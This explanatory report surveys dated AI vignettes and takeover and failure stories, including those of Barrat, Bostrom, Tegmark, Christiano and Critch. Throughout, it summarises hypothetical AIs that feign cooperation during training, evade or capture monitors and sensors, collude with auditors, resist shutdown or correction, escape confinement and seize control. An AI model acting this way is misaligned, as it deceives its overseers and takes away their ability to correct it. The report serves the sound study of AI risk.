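# Dated AI vignettes from 2019 to 2026: how stories about the future of AI came to be written and researched

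## What a dated AI vignette is

A dated AI vignette is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop that assigns events to calendar dates and that its author presents as realistic. Researchers worried about AI risk took up the form in the early 2020s, partly because they found their own discussions too abstract. People argued about whether progress would be fast or slow but rarely wrote down what they expected the world to look like in a given year. The best-known example, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows an invented company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 towards AI that surpasses people, and has two endings.

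The word "vignette" was in use by 2021, when the research group AI Impacts organised an online workshop. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, uses the word as another name for a plausible "future history", a narrative of coming events told as if by a later historian. Some writers call this a trajectory. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the first-named author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for the workshop.

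### Three conditions

A text is a dated AI vignette if its events have dates, each event follows from earlier ones, and the author presents the whole as realistic.

The dates vary in precision. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has one chapter per year, while *AI 2027* splits 2025 into parts. In both cases, readers can later compare the story with what happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this as a reason for writing, since publishing concrete predictions alongside other people's disagreements lets readers work out years later who was right.

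The second condition excludes a list of predictions with years attached. In *What 2026 looks like*, the largest models of 2023 use a significant fraction of the world's AI chip output. Manufacturers build new factories, and the chip shortage eases in 2024. In 2025 researchers combine a language model with game-playing methods to master Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The same technique makes AI assistants useful in 2026, investment rises sharply, and chips run short again. Without the Diplomacy result, the story would not explain why the assistants became useful.

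"Realistic" is a weaker claim than "likely". Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no similarly detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible to him, and he fully expected the world to diverge from his story quickly. These statements are consistent because a story can be the best available at its level of detail and still very probably be wrong somewhere. If a story contains twenty events and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, all twenty happen about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

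### Four similar things

A probability forecast puts a number on a single event. Kokotajlo made one too, in a later comment on his story, where he gave about 2029 as his median for very advanced AI, the year by which he thought its arrival as likely as not. Such a forecast needs no account of how the world gets there, and the story doesn't state its own chance of coming true. The two can also point to different years. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' modal year for human-level AI, the single most likely one, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. Her modal year is 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2030. *Two new AI futures mapped out* reports that the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, published two detailed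 futures for 2035 and separately put questions about key milestones to the forecasting site Metaculus.

Scenario planning is an older and closer relative of the dated AI vignette. Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. In 1967 he led an exercise at the Hudson Institute about the year 2000, and two planners from the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part. According to the business history *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the exercise produced essentially two worlds, a harmonious one organised around free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" full of protectionism and government direction. Shell's planners did not have to believe in either, but the second made an impression because it alerted the company that politics,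 more than geology, might limit the supply of oil.

The method grew out of a distrust of forecasts. Wack (1985) observed in *Scenarios* that forecasting errors had become more frequent since the early 1970s and were occasionally dramatic. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) attributes these errors to the assumption in most forecasts that tomorrow will resemble today, which makes them fail exactly when something large changes. Shell instead considered several futures and committed to none. It still does so in *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), which sets out three contrasting worlds and warns investors that none is a prediction. Planners have also applied the approach to AI. For example, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) for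 the Centre for Future Generations, also presents five scenarios.

Someone writing a dated vignette faces the same unpredictable world but commits to one course of events, accepting that it may be publicly wrong. A single scenario, read alone, can look just like a vignette. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events, and recommends the form because it forces the analyst to deal with details that abstract thinking lets him avoid. Kokotajlo reported much the same experience half a century later, when constantly asking what would really happen next made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew. But *The Use of Scenarios* also states that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device" and advises analysts not to confine themselves to the most probable situations, whereas a vignette writer tries to stay with the most probable ones.

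A threat model explains how harm could come about, but not when. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote several short accounts of this kind about AI going badly. Kokotajlo thought they were close to what he wanted, but complained that they contained no dates, no durations and hardly any numbers. In this report, "failure story" means a text like Christiano's. A failure story can be right about its mechanism whether the events happen in 2030 or 2060, so it is less likely to be wrong than a vignette but also much harder to check.

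Science fiction also often has dates. The film *Terminator 2* (1991) puts the machines' attack on humanity on 29 August 1997, but the date serves the plot, and nobody involved offered it as a forecast. Kokotajlo distinguished vignettes from fiction by the order in which they are written. Most authors begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future and isn't arranged to entertain. This is a good test of method but a poor definition of fiction, since a novelist can also write forwards. Whether a dated story is a vignette or science fiction depends on what its author claims about it.

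### The vocabulary the stories share

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. *AI 2027* puts the run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3×10^23 FLOP, the run for GPT-4 at 2×10^25, and the run for the fictional Agent-1 at 4×10^27, or 200 times GPT-4. Kokotajlo's 2021 story puts the largest run of 2024 at about 5×10^25. Because both texts use the same unit, readers can compare them and see that the later one assumes far more computation.

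Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI about as capable as skilled humans across cognitive work. Definitions vary a good deal, so two people who both write "AGI in 2030" may disagree about what will exist in 2030. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task.

Alignment is the question of whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. *What 2026 looks like* has a harmless example, in which a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged and measures engagement by the length of conversations. The chatbot learns to stall, and the developers notice and fix the problem by adjusting the training signal. Most of the darker stories are based on the worry that a far more capable system might have unintended goals that nobody notices in time. This could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong goals gain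 lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, warns of a separate danger. Even if alignment succeeds, it says, a handful of people in command of obedient superintelligences could end up controlling the world.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow according to its length. One possible cause of a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each improvement makes them better at that research. Some authors use the two terms almost interchangeably, but a takeoff could also happen gradually, with people still doing most of the research.

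### Two borderline cases

The essayist Gwern's short story about a very fast takeoff, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), falls outside the definition, although each event plainly follows from the previous ones and Gwern based the plot's mechanisms on published machine learning research. Its section headings run from "1 Second" through "1 Hour" and "1 Day" to "1 Week", and the year is "20XX". Because the story gives durations without dates, events in any particular year cannot prove it wrong. If it asserts anything, it is that a takeoff could take days once it had begun. Gwern also does not claim that things will go this way. He labels the piece fictional and hopes that it will stretch the reader's imagination. If he had replaced "20XX" with a real year, the story would meet the first condition, but it would still be doubtful whether it met the third.

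*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is harder to classify. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the world delays it until 2040. The scenario has dates and a chain of causes, but AI Futures Project presents it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and denies that it is a best guess about the future. The project does, however, offer the effects of governments adopting the plan as predictions. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that America makes wise choices because the story stipulates it, while every other country has to behave believably, including by trying to thwart America where it has reason to.

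Shell calls a scenario exploratory when its planners assume no particular outcome, and normative when they fix a goal, such as limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and work out how the world might meet it. *AI 2040* resembles the normative kind, but its authors also want readers to make the premise come true.

*AI 2040* as a whole therefore fails the third condition, although the part after the agreement meets it. It is most exactly described as a dated vignette built on a stipulated premise. If 2029 passes without an agreement, that won't refute the forecast, because its condition was never met. Refuting it would require an agreement much like the one described, after which China or the AI companies behaved quite differently from the forecast.

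Every vignette arguably contains stipulations. Kokotajlo admitted to making up a lot in 2021, but he filled the gaps with the most plausible thing he could think of. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the American government does what the authors think it should.

### Six questions to ask of each text

The conditions determine only whether a text is a dated AI vignette. Its value as evidence depends on the answers to six questions, which are the same for every text.

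1. Does it give dates, and how fine are they? A story that names only years leaves its author more room than one that names months.

2. In what order did the author write it? Forward writing means writing one period, treating it as having happened, and only then writing the next, with no ending fixed in advance. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked this way, reached an ending, threw the draft away and did it again. Their second ending has a different origin: they wrote it because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The first ending is therefore better evidence of where the authors' assumptions lead.

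3. Does it give numbers? Kokotajlo quoted a wish of Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, for a trajectory that would state world GDP in every year up to the intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said that he could not write even one consistent story of that kind, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. Numbers expose contradictions that prose can hide, such as an economy transformed by AI that somehow grows at its usual rate.

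4. What does its author claim for it? The answers range from a thought experiment, through one plausible path among several, to a best guess. Readers often miss the label, and criticism that suits a best guess may be beside the point for a thought experiment.

5. What research supports it? In 2021 Kokotajlo borrowed a colleague's forecast of falling training costs, adjusted it, and relied on his own judgement for most of the rest. *AI 2027* came with supplements, research documents published beside the scenario to justify particular assumptions.

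6. Who criticised it before publication? Kokotajlo and colleagues had comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-played simulations in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) made criticism the core of its method. Authors were to draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the objections subsided. The weakness of that stopping rule is that critics who share an author's assumptions will run out of objections early, so it matters who they were as well as how many.

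## AI takeover stories in books of the 2010s

Four books published between 2013 and 2017 describe in some detail a world with machines more capable than people. Three of them explain how an AI system, or the company that owns it, comes to rule, and the fourth describes a society that is already stable. None gives a year, so they aren't dated vignettes, but they contain the plot of a single system pulling far ahead of everyone else, which later writers either reused or set out to replace.

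### Barrat's Busy Child

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) opens with an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. The makers expect an intelligence explosion, so they have disconnected the machine from every network. It passes human level, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

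Barrat expects such a system to seek resources and greater abilities and to avoid being turned off, because these help it achieve whatever goal its makers gave it. It therefore tries to escape. It can copy itself to compare strategies, promise its makers wealth and long life, or play dead so that they might connect it to a network to find out what went wrong. Once free, it takes control of infrastructure, gains the ability to build things, and uses the planet's matter for its own purposes, killing everyone without malice.

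The arithmetic in the opening is consistent. Growing from 1 to 1,000 in steps of 3% takes about 234 steps, or one about every twelve minutes over two days. But this assumes that every step gains the full 3%, and Barrat gives no reason why it would. If each rewrite gained 1% less than the one before (3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94%), the Busy Child would never exceed about twenty times its starting level.

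Later in the chapter, Barrat miscalculates how fast microscopic machines would multiply. He imagines them copying themselves every minute and a half and numbering more than 68 billion after ten hours, but reaching 68 billion takes only 36 doublings, or 54 minutes. The error doesn't affect his warning, and readers can find it only because he gave figures.

The meaning of "a thousand times more intelligent" is less clear. The Busy Child measures itself with IQ tests. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded the following year that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

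Barrat does mention rival AIs. He asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice, whose enemies are the cats. The cats are no doubt building a superintelligence too, so the prisoner can offer the mice protection from it in exchange for freedom. The cats' machine never appears in the story. Barrat holds that the first AI able to improve itself has already won, and the rival matters only because the mice fear it.

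Barrat openly sets out to warn readers that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and that this is likely unless people prepare very carefully. In Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* he called for a science of understanding superintelligent machines before we share the planet with them. But at one point in the chapter he writes that any behaviour we can attribute to a superintelligence is potentially as true as any other, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about what it will want. Bostrom was more careful. He argued that agents with very different goals would nearly all have reason to survive and gather resources, and that we can predict this without being able to predict how they would act on those reasons.

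### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is an academic book, and its takeover scenario is an outline with no characters. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a set of notes that Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote for an online reading group, summarises the sequence:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself. At first they do most of the work, and the AI gradually takes over more of it.
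2. The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. An intelligence explosion follows, and the AI acquires whatever abilities it still lacks.
3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be cooperative and, if its makers have confined it, escapes.
4. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

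Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter in such a takeover: improving intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In his scenario the AI initially needs only the first, because a system that is good enough at improving itself can develop the other five.

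Before he begins the story, he states its main assumption, that a superintelligence wants power and has no peers. He leaves why it would want power to the next chapter. For the lack of peers, he relies on an earlier argument that the first superintelligence might well gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

Bostrom did not offer the sequence as a forecast. He included a more specific plan by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which the AI deceives or bribes people into acting for it in the physical world. He told readers not to fixate on the details, since nobody can know them. He argued that any such plan can at best set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because it could do at least as well as any plan a person can think of and would probably find a quicker one.

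Bostrom's scenario is very hard to refute, partly because he stipulates that the AI won't adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can foresee its failure. A critic who finds a flaw in one step has therefore only found a step the AI wouldn't take. But the scenario can serve as a lower bound only if at least one plan works. If every plan anyone writes down has a serious flaw, the scenario adds nothing to the general belief that a much greater intelligence would think of something.

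### Tegmark's Omega Team

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, begins with a much longer story, "The Tale of the Omega Team". Nautilus published a slightly shortened version as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team is a research group inside a technology company. Its colleagues know about the group but think it is decades away from general AI, and the group hides how close it is. At nine o'clock on a Friday morning, the team starts up an AI called Prometheus, which is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By two that afternoon, Prometheus is on its fifth version and far ahead of what they expected. By nightfall, it is doing piecework on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earning more than two dollars for every dollar the team spends on renting computing.

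The team does not trust Prometheus, so they keep it off the internet and sell only products that cannot carry a dangerous program into the world. This rules out computer games, the obvious first choice, so they make animated films. The films earn $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three. The team uses Prometheus's research to launch inventions through companies around the world, and no outsider knows that the companies have the same owner. Free news channels follow within a year, and about two years after the launch they begin to steer public opinion. Parties that support the team's programme win elections, national budgets shrink, and an alliance funded by the team's companies takes over the work of governments.

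In Tegmark's story, each event depends on earlier ones, as in a vignette. The team makes films because of its safety rule, and it needs the income from them to build its news channels. The growth rates are also consistent, since money that grows by 9% an hour doubles in eight hours and grows about eightfold in a day. Growth in his story also has limits, unlike in Barrat's. The team finds that it can't take more than about $1 million a day out of Mechanical Turk without attracting attention, so it has to look for another business.

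In this story, people take over the world using an AI, Prometheus, that does as they ask. *AI 2040* would warn about this danger nine years later. Impett writes in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, that Tegmark nevertheless insists Prometheus would escape its owners' control sooner or later.

Tegmark presents the tale as fiction and ends it by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could happen, and whether they would want it to. The book's chapter on the intelligence explosion also covers other possibilities, with separate sections on Prometheus taking over by itself and on slow takeoffs with several powers.

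The weakest point in the plot is that the project stays secret. The company's chief executive warns the team that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. The reader never learns whether he is right, because no government finds out, even though the team spends years building data centres, hiring scientists in several countries and buying up news networks.

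### Why one system gets so far ahead

All three stories need a leader that no rival can catch. Whether that is plausible depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one started earlier. If capability grows a thousandfold every two days, as it does for the Busy Child, a rival that is one day behind has about 3% of the leader's capability. If capability doubles once a year, a rival that is six months behind has about 71%. A small head start is therefore decisive in a fast takeoff but only useful in a slow one. Tegmark's takeover lasts for years, so he needs secrecy, because competitors who knew what they were competing with would have time to catch up.

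A thirtyfold lead in intelligence may not bring thirty times the power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. In an objection included in Grace's notes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in the evolution that led to humans had brought no such dominance. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

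Members of the reading group pursued the same point. One argued that human capabilities have grown enormously over the last 20,000 years without any comparable change in the brain, so the growth must come from accumulated culture. Another answered that prehistoric humans had already spread across the planet in a way that chimpanzees never did. Both can be right, since culture may explain the recent growth while an older difference between humans and chimpanzees made it possible. The important question for the takeover stories is how quickly an AI could acquire what took people thousands of years to accumulate. Much of that is in writing, which a machine could read in days, but factories, institutions and practical experience would take longer to acquire.

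Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano both considered the assumption of a single leader before writing stories of their own. They commented on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's post on decisive strategic advantage. Christiano rejected the idea of one system seizing power in a sudden takeover, but a 2025 book returned to it with a story about an AI called Sable.

### Hanson's settled society

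Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the hardest of the four to classify. Hanson, an economist, imagines that people learn to run copies of human brains as software. He uses economics and other social sciences to infer how these copies, which he calls "ems", would live, work, organise their cities and compete for jobs. The book describes its society in far more detail than the other three do, and it focuses on competition, which Barrat and Tegmark mostly leave in the background.

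But Hanson describes how this society works once it exists, and he says much less about how the world would get there. A description of a stable society has no chain of events, so his book fails the second condition for a vignette as well as the first. Like a failure story, it is hard to check, because nothing that happens before the ems arrive would do much to confirm or refute it.

### What the books left out

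In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that very few people had even attempted to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. This is fair if the path has to start from the present and pass through a recognisable world. Otherwise it may seem harsh, since Bostrom had set out four phases of an AI takeover and Tegmark had written a full story about one.

The takeover stories by Barrat, Tegmark and Bostrom don't give a year. Barrat's is in the present tense, Tegmark's gives only the hour and the day of the week, and Bostrom's is divided into phases with neither dates nor lengths. Bostrom also worked backwards from the ending. He began with a superintelligence that wants to dominate the world and asked how it could succeed.

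The stories drew mostly on general arguments about goals and intelligence. Barrat also drew on conversations, and a Science News review describes his book, *Our Final Invention*, as a chronicle of his discussions with scientists and engineers. Tegmark received the most visible feedback before publication. He thanks more than twenty people for comments on the manuscript, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the alignment researcher Nate Soares, but it is unclear whether any of them checked whether his story was plausible.

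Governments and rival companies hardly act. The exception is a shorter story in a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, in which society reacts at every stage and its reactions lead it into danger. AI systems cause accidents, which start a public debate. Some people demand tighter regulation and others want better engineering, but the industry has enough momentum to carry on. Smarter systems then have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer and end up trusting a system that behaves well only while it is weak.

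One member of the reading group worried about a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut down the stock markets before it let one actor become so dominant. If that is right, a story about the trading AI has to explain why nobody closes the markets, or what the AI does after they close.

The stories also have little connection with the machine learning of their time. Barrat names organisations that were working on AI, such as Google and DARPA, the American defence research agency, but none of their projects produces the Busy Child. Bostrom defines his seed AI by what it can do and leaves open how anyone would build it. Tegmark comes closest, because Prometheus learns from a stored copy of much of the web, similar to how developers later trained large language models. But his story begins when Prometheus is already almost as good as its makers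 at designing AI, and he does not describe the systems that came before it or their abilities and limits.

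## Failure stories without dates, 2019–2021

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, tells two stories in which people lose control through a process that many of them partly understand. In both, companies and governments have already put AI to work throughout the economy, and no system is far ahead of the others. Christiano argued that failure would probably look like this rather than the surprise takeover by a single system described in the books by Barrat and Bostrom. He also argued for each step in the stories, including why AI systems would seek power.

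Christiano supposed that nobody had solved alignment, which he calls "intent alignment", and that takeoff was slow. In Ben Pace's summary of the discussion (2020), "slow" means that the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, so growth reaches about 19% a year before it reaches 100%. If takeoff were much faster, Christiano expected events to look more like the older stories, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory. He was describing what failure would look like if it happened, and he wrote in the comments that his median outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

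### Part I: getting what can be measured

Christiano thought that machine learning, which improves a system by trial and error against a score, would help far more with persuading Bob to vote for Alice than with helping Bob decide whether he should. A campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, but no quick result shows whether help with his decision was any good. He also expected machine learning to be better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

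People would therefore give AI systems measurable proxies for what they really want, with profit standing in for value to customers and the number of complaints for safety. The proxies would work at first. Eventually, companies would profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and law enforcement would keep complaints down by suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. But the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to AI systems too, which also need something easy to measure. A country that stops using AI falls behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something is. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) for the podcast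 AXRP, Christiano compared the result to being a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens, without learning why or whom to blame.

Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why AI should make things worse when organisations already chase what they can measure. Christiano replied that current machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, but conceded that AI need not work this way. Part I therefore depends on the kind of AI that people build, and a method for training systems on goals that are hard to measure would remove its main premise. Christiano thought that finding such a method would in some sense solve alignment.

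The researcher Carl Shulman had a different complaint, that posts like this one misled readers into believing that no armed takeover occurs. He pointed to a Vox article that had drawn this conclusion. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the end state. He did not expect robots to kill people early in Part I, because developers could train systems to avoid anything that looks bad on video, but he expected a takeover by force soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. Someone who read only the post could easily imagine decades of slow decline.

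Shulman also doubted that the situation in Part I could last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better ones and undo the manipulation, and if people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

In Part I, the systems do what their training rewards. In Part II, some of them have goals of their own. The argument has six steps:

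1. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that score well.
2. If progress continues, some of these systems will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals.
3. A system that wants influence will also score well, because a good score is a way to get influence.
4. Training therefore doesn't remove such systems. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.
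5. People can suppress these systems only while they can see through them. Once AI systems reason better than people, the monitoring must itself be automatic, and the monitors may come to seek influence too.
6. The systems stay useful and harmless as long as society could recover from their misbehaviour. When it could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they gain more by ceasing to cooperate.

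A reader thought the third step might be circular. Christiano answered with the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that a good training score would help it get paperclips. It would then score well, so training would keep it.

The main uncertainty is how often training would produce such systems, and Christiano said he did not know. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is only one narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from pretence. He considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

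The breakdown probably comes when society is already under strain, for example during a war or after a natural disaster. A few automated systems fail, which puts others in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and those systems fail too. Christiano also described a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned the last step in the comments. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police one another. He noted that the world's leaders could also all launch coups on the same day, but this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, suggested that a catastrophe might offer some systems a faster or surer route to power than the existing rules. He cited China's warlord era as a precedent, when many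 military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo replied that the outcome depended on whether enough systems would act together while others opposed them, which seemed difficult if each had the power of a company and fairly easy if each had the power of a country. Christiano didn't specify how much any one system controls, so his post can't settle this.

Wei Dai objected that AI could go wrong in too many ways for a single story to cover most of the probability. He worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the only danger. Christiano answered that he wanted to show only what happens if intent alignment fails. His story did not require fast takeoff or war, so that people could separate objections to the basic risk from objections to things that would make it worse.

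Ngo went back to Christiano's post over a year later, looking for examples to quote, and found it "all very vague". He couldn't tell whether AI systems would need to control armies, or only basic infrastructure, before a breakdown became irreversible, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano had written that any precise vision of catastrophe would be highly unlikely, which may be why he gave so few details.

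Part II is closer to Bostrom than the opening of the post suggests. Kokotajlo pointed out in the same comments that Bostrom's AI, which prepares in secret and then turns on its makers, matches Christiano's influence-seekers fairly well. The main differences are that Christiano describes many such systems and that people have already given them responsible jobs.

### Why people might not be able to turn back

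Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tried to repair a weakness in Part I. If AI systems optimise for poor proxies but don't kill anyone, people could presumably change course later, and the damage would be temporary. After about 70 hours of work, Clarke described five mechanisms that might stop them:

- Companies and governments that give up AI lose ground to those that keep it.
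- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- The official figures look good, so it is honestly unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people no longer learn the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist correction, because it would lower their scores.

Clarke found the first three of these mechanisms in climate change. He found competition and dependency in the spread of agriculture, which arguably made human life worse for thousands of years. His closest historical parallel was the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. But in 1848 alone, the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's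 money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

These cases show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they lead to changes that are very hard to reverse, because Clarke chose cases where that happened. He called the evidence far from decisive and recommended looking for counterexamples. The New Zealand case arguably fits Part II better than Part I, since the British had interests of their own from the beginning.

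Clarke's clearest example of a failed proxy is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. According to a podcast he cites, reported crime in New York fell by 80%, while officers interviewed about it put the real fall at around 40%. If both figures are right, and the police had previously recorded every crime, two out of every three remaining crimes were missing from the statistics. People eventually caught the tampering, but Clarke feared that it would be harder to catch in AI systems.

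He also asked how bad the final state of Part I would be, and listed possibilities ranging from gradual human extinction to a world much better than the present one. Two careful readers could place the story's ending at opposite ends of this range, which is perhaps the best evidence that Ngo was right about its vagueness.

### Critch's competing companies

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch, is a story about competition between companies. Several companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it replaces most of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies start trading mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, so it is difficult to show in court that anyone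 has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against human long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then retold the story with some details changed but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the new companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there whoever is in front, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up.

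Retelling a story this way can show which details matter, but only among those the author varies. Competition remains strong in every version of the production web, and regulators always fail. The versions therefore support Critch's claim that the order of events is unimportant, but they do not test his claim that competition drives the outcome.

Christiano objected that a company whose AI really did serve its shareholders could also automate fully and join the same network of trade. If such a company would have no good reason to use its resources against its owners' interests, then misaligned AI causes the disaster in the story, and competition only speeds it up. One possible reason is that every owner may want clean water and still gain by using a little more of it than the others do. That would be an ordinary problem of shared resources, which governments sometimes solve. Critch thought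 it was necessary both to give AI systems the right preferences and to reduce competitive pressure.

One version of Critch's story numbers its days. Automated organisations appear on "Day 1", five exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. If every factory occupied a hectare and none ran out of materials, the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth in about thirteen days. In the story this takes months, so materials or transport must slow the factories down a great deal. Critch mentions that they exhaust their resources but gives no figure.

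### Christiano's second story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier. "Outer" alignment concerns whether developers train a system towards the right goal, and "inner" alignment whether the system adopts the goal they train it towards. In this story, inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem. The systems adopt the goal their training rewarded, which is that nothing should ever look wrong to people.

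The story begins with a boom. AI systems design and run factories and decide where to invest. People can no longer follow the systems' reasoning, so they judge them by results. In some early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to fake good quarterly results. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras, and these measures work.

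But AI systems increasingly build and maintain the cameras too. People can't tell whether a factory makes weapons or household goods without asking another AI system. People train some systems to look for hidden dangers, but these always find one and can never explain it in terms a person understands, so everyone learns to ignore them. Finally, the systems take control of all the sensors at once, feed them good news permanently, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

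This is the most detailed of Christiano's failure stories, and it answers part of Ngo's complaint. It shows how people who do nearly everything right might still fail, because they can only improve their monitoring by using measures they already have. But Christiano wrote that alignment was harder in the story than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and he placed the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He thought it more likely that things would become a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and nobody able to stop them.

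### Sorting the stories

By 2021 there were so many takeover stories that readers could lose track of how they differed. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (2021) introduces two posts in which Clarke and Samuel Martin tried to sort them. They separate the scenarios by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and which misaligned goals the systems have. The table applies these three variables to the stories described so far.

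| Story | Speed | Systems | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat's Busy Child | Sudden | One | Its makers' goal, pursued without regard for people |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Gradual | Many | Measurable proxies |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Gradual, with a sudden breakdown | Many | Goals of the systems' own |
| Critch's production web | Gradual in three versions, rapid in one | Many | Roughly, maximum production |
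| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Gradual | Many | Nothing ever looks wrong |

Clarke and Martin also compared the scenarios by other features, such as how general the AI systems are, how much they resemble one another and whether they coordinate. Ngo and Wei Dai had disagreed about the last of these.

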